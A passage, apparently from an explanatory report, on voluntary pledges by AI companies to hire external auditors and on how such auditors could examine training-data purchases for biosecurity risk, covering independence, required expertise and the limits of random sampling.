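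The companies have since set deadlines of December 31 for hiring the auditors "to monitor model safety" and January 31, 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

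The accord's controls concern what models can do, including biosecurity and chemical threats, and whether they behave as intended. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a company can't control biological risks without knowing what virus data it trained on. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends screening training data, authenticating its provenance and logging activity, all of which would give the auditor something to inspect. An auditor of model safety would probably have less reason to look for a stolen Slack archive, because using it may be illegal without making the model any more dangerous.

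Auditing purchases also takes different skills. An accountant can follow invoices from the developer to the vendor but may not recognise a dangerous table of virus data, while a virologist may not know how to read a broker's books. The auditor would also need access to the vendor's records, which the developer can grant only if its contracts provide for it. And if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor could lose next year's work by writing a critical report. A regulator or a court could appoint the auditor instead, as in the neutral testing that Mukherjee and Chang propose.

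Even a competent and independent auditor can't look at everything. Suppose a developer made 3,000 purchases of data and the auditor examines 60 of them at random. The chance of finding at least one bad purchase is about 95% if 150 were bad, but about 6% if only three were. Random sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread careless buying. To find a single corpus containing 4,000 rewritten virus tables, the auditor would do better to start with the vendors that wouldn't name their sources.
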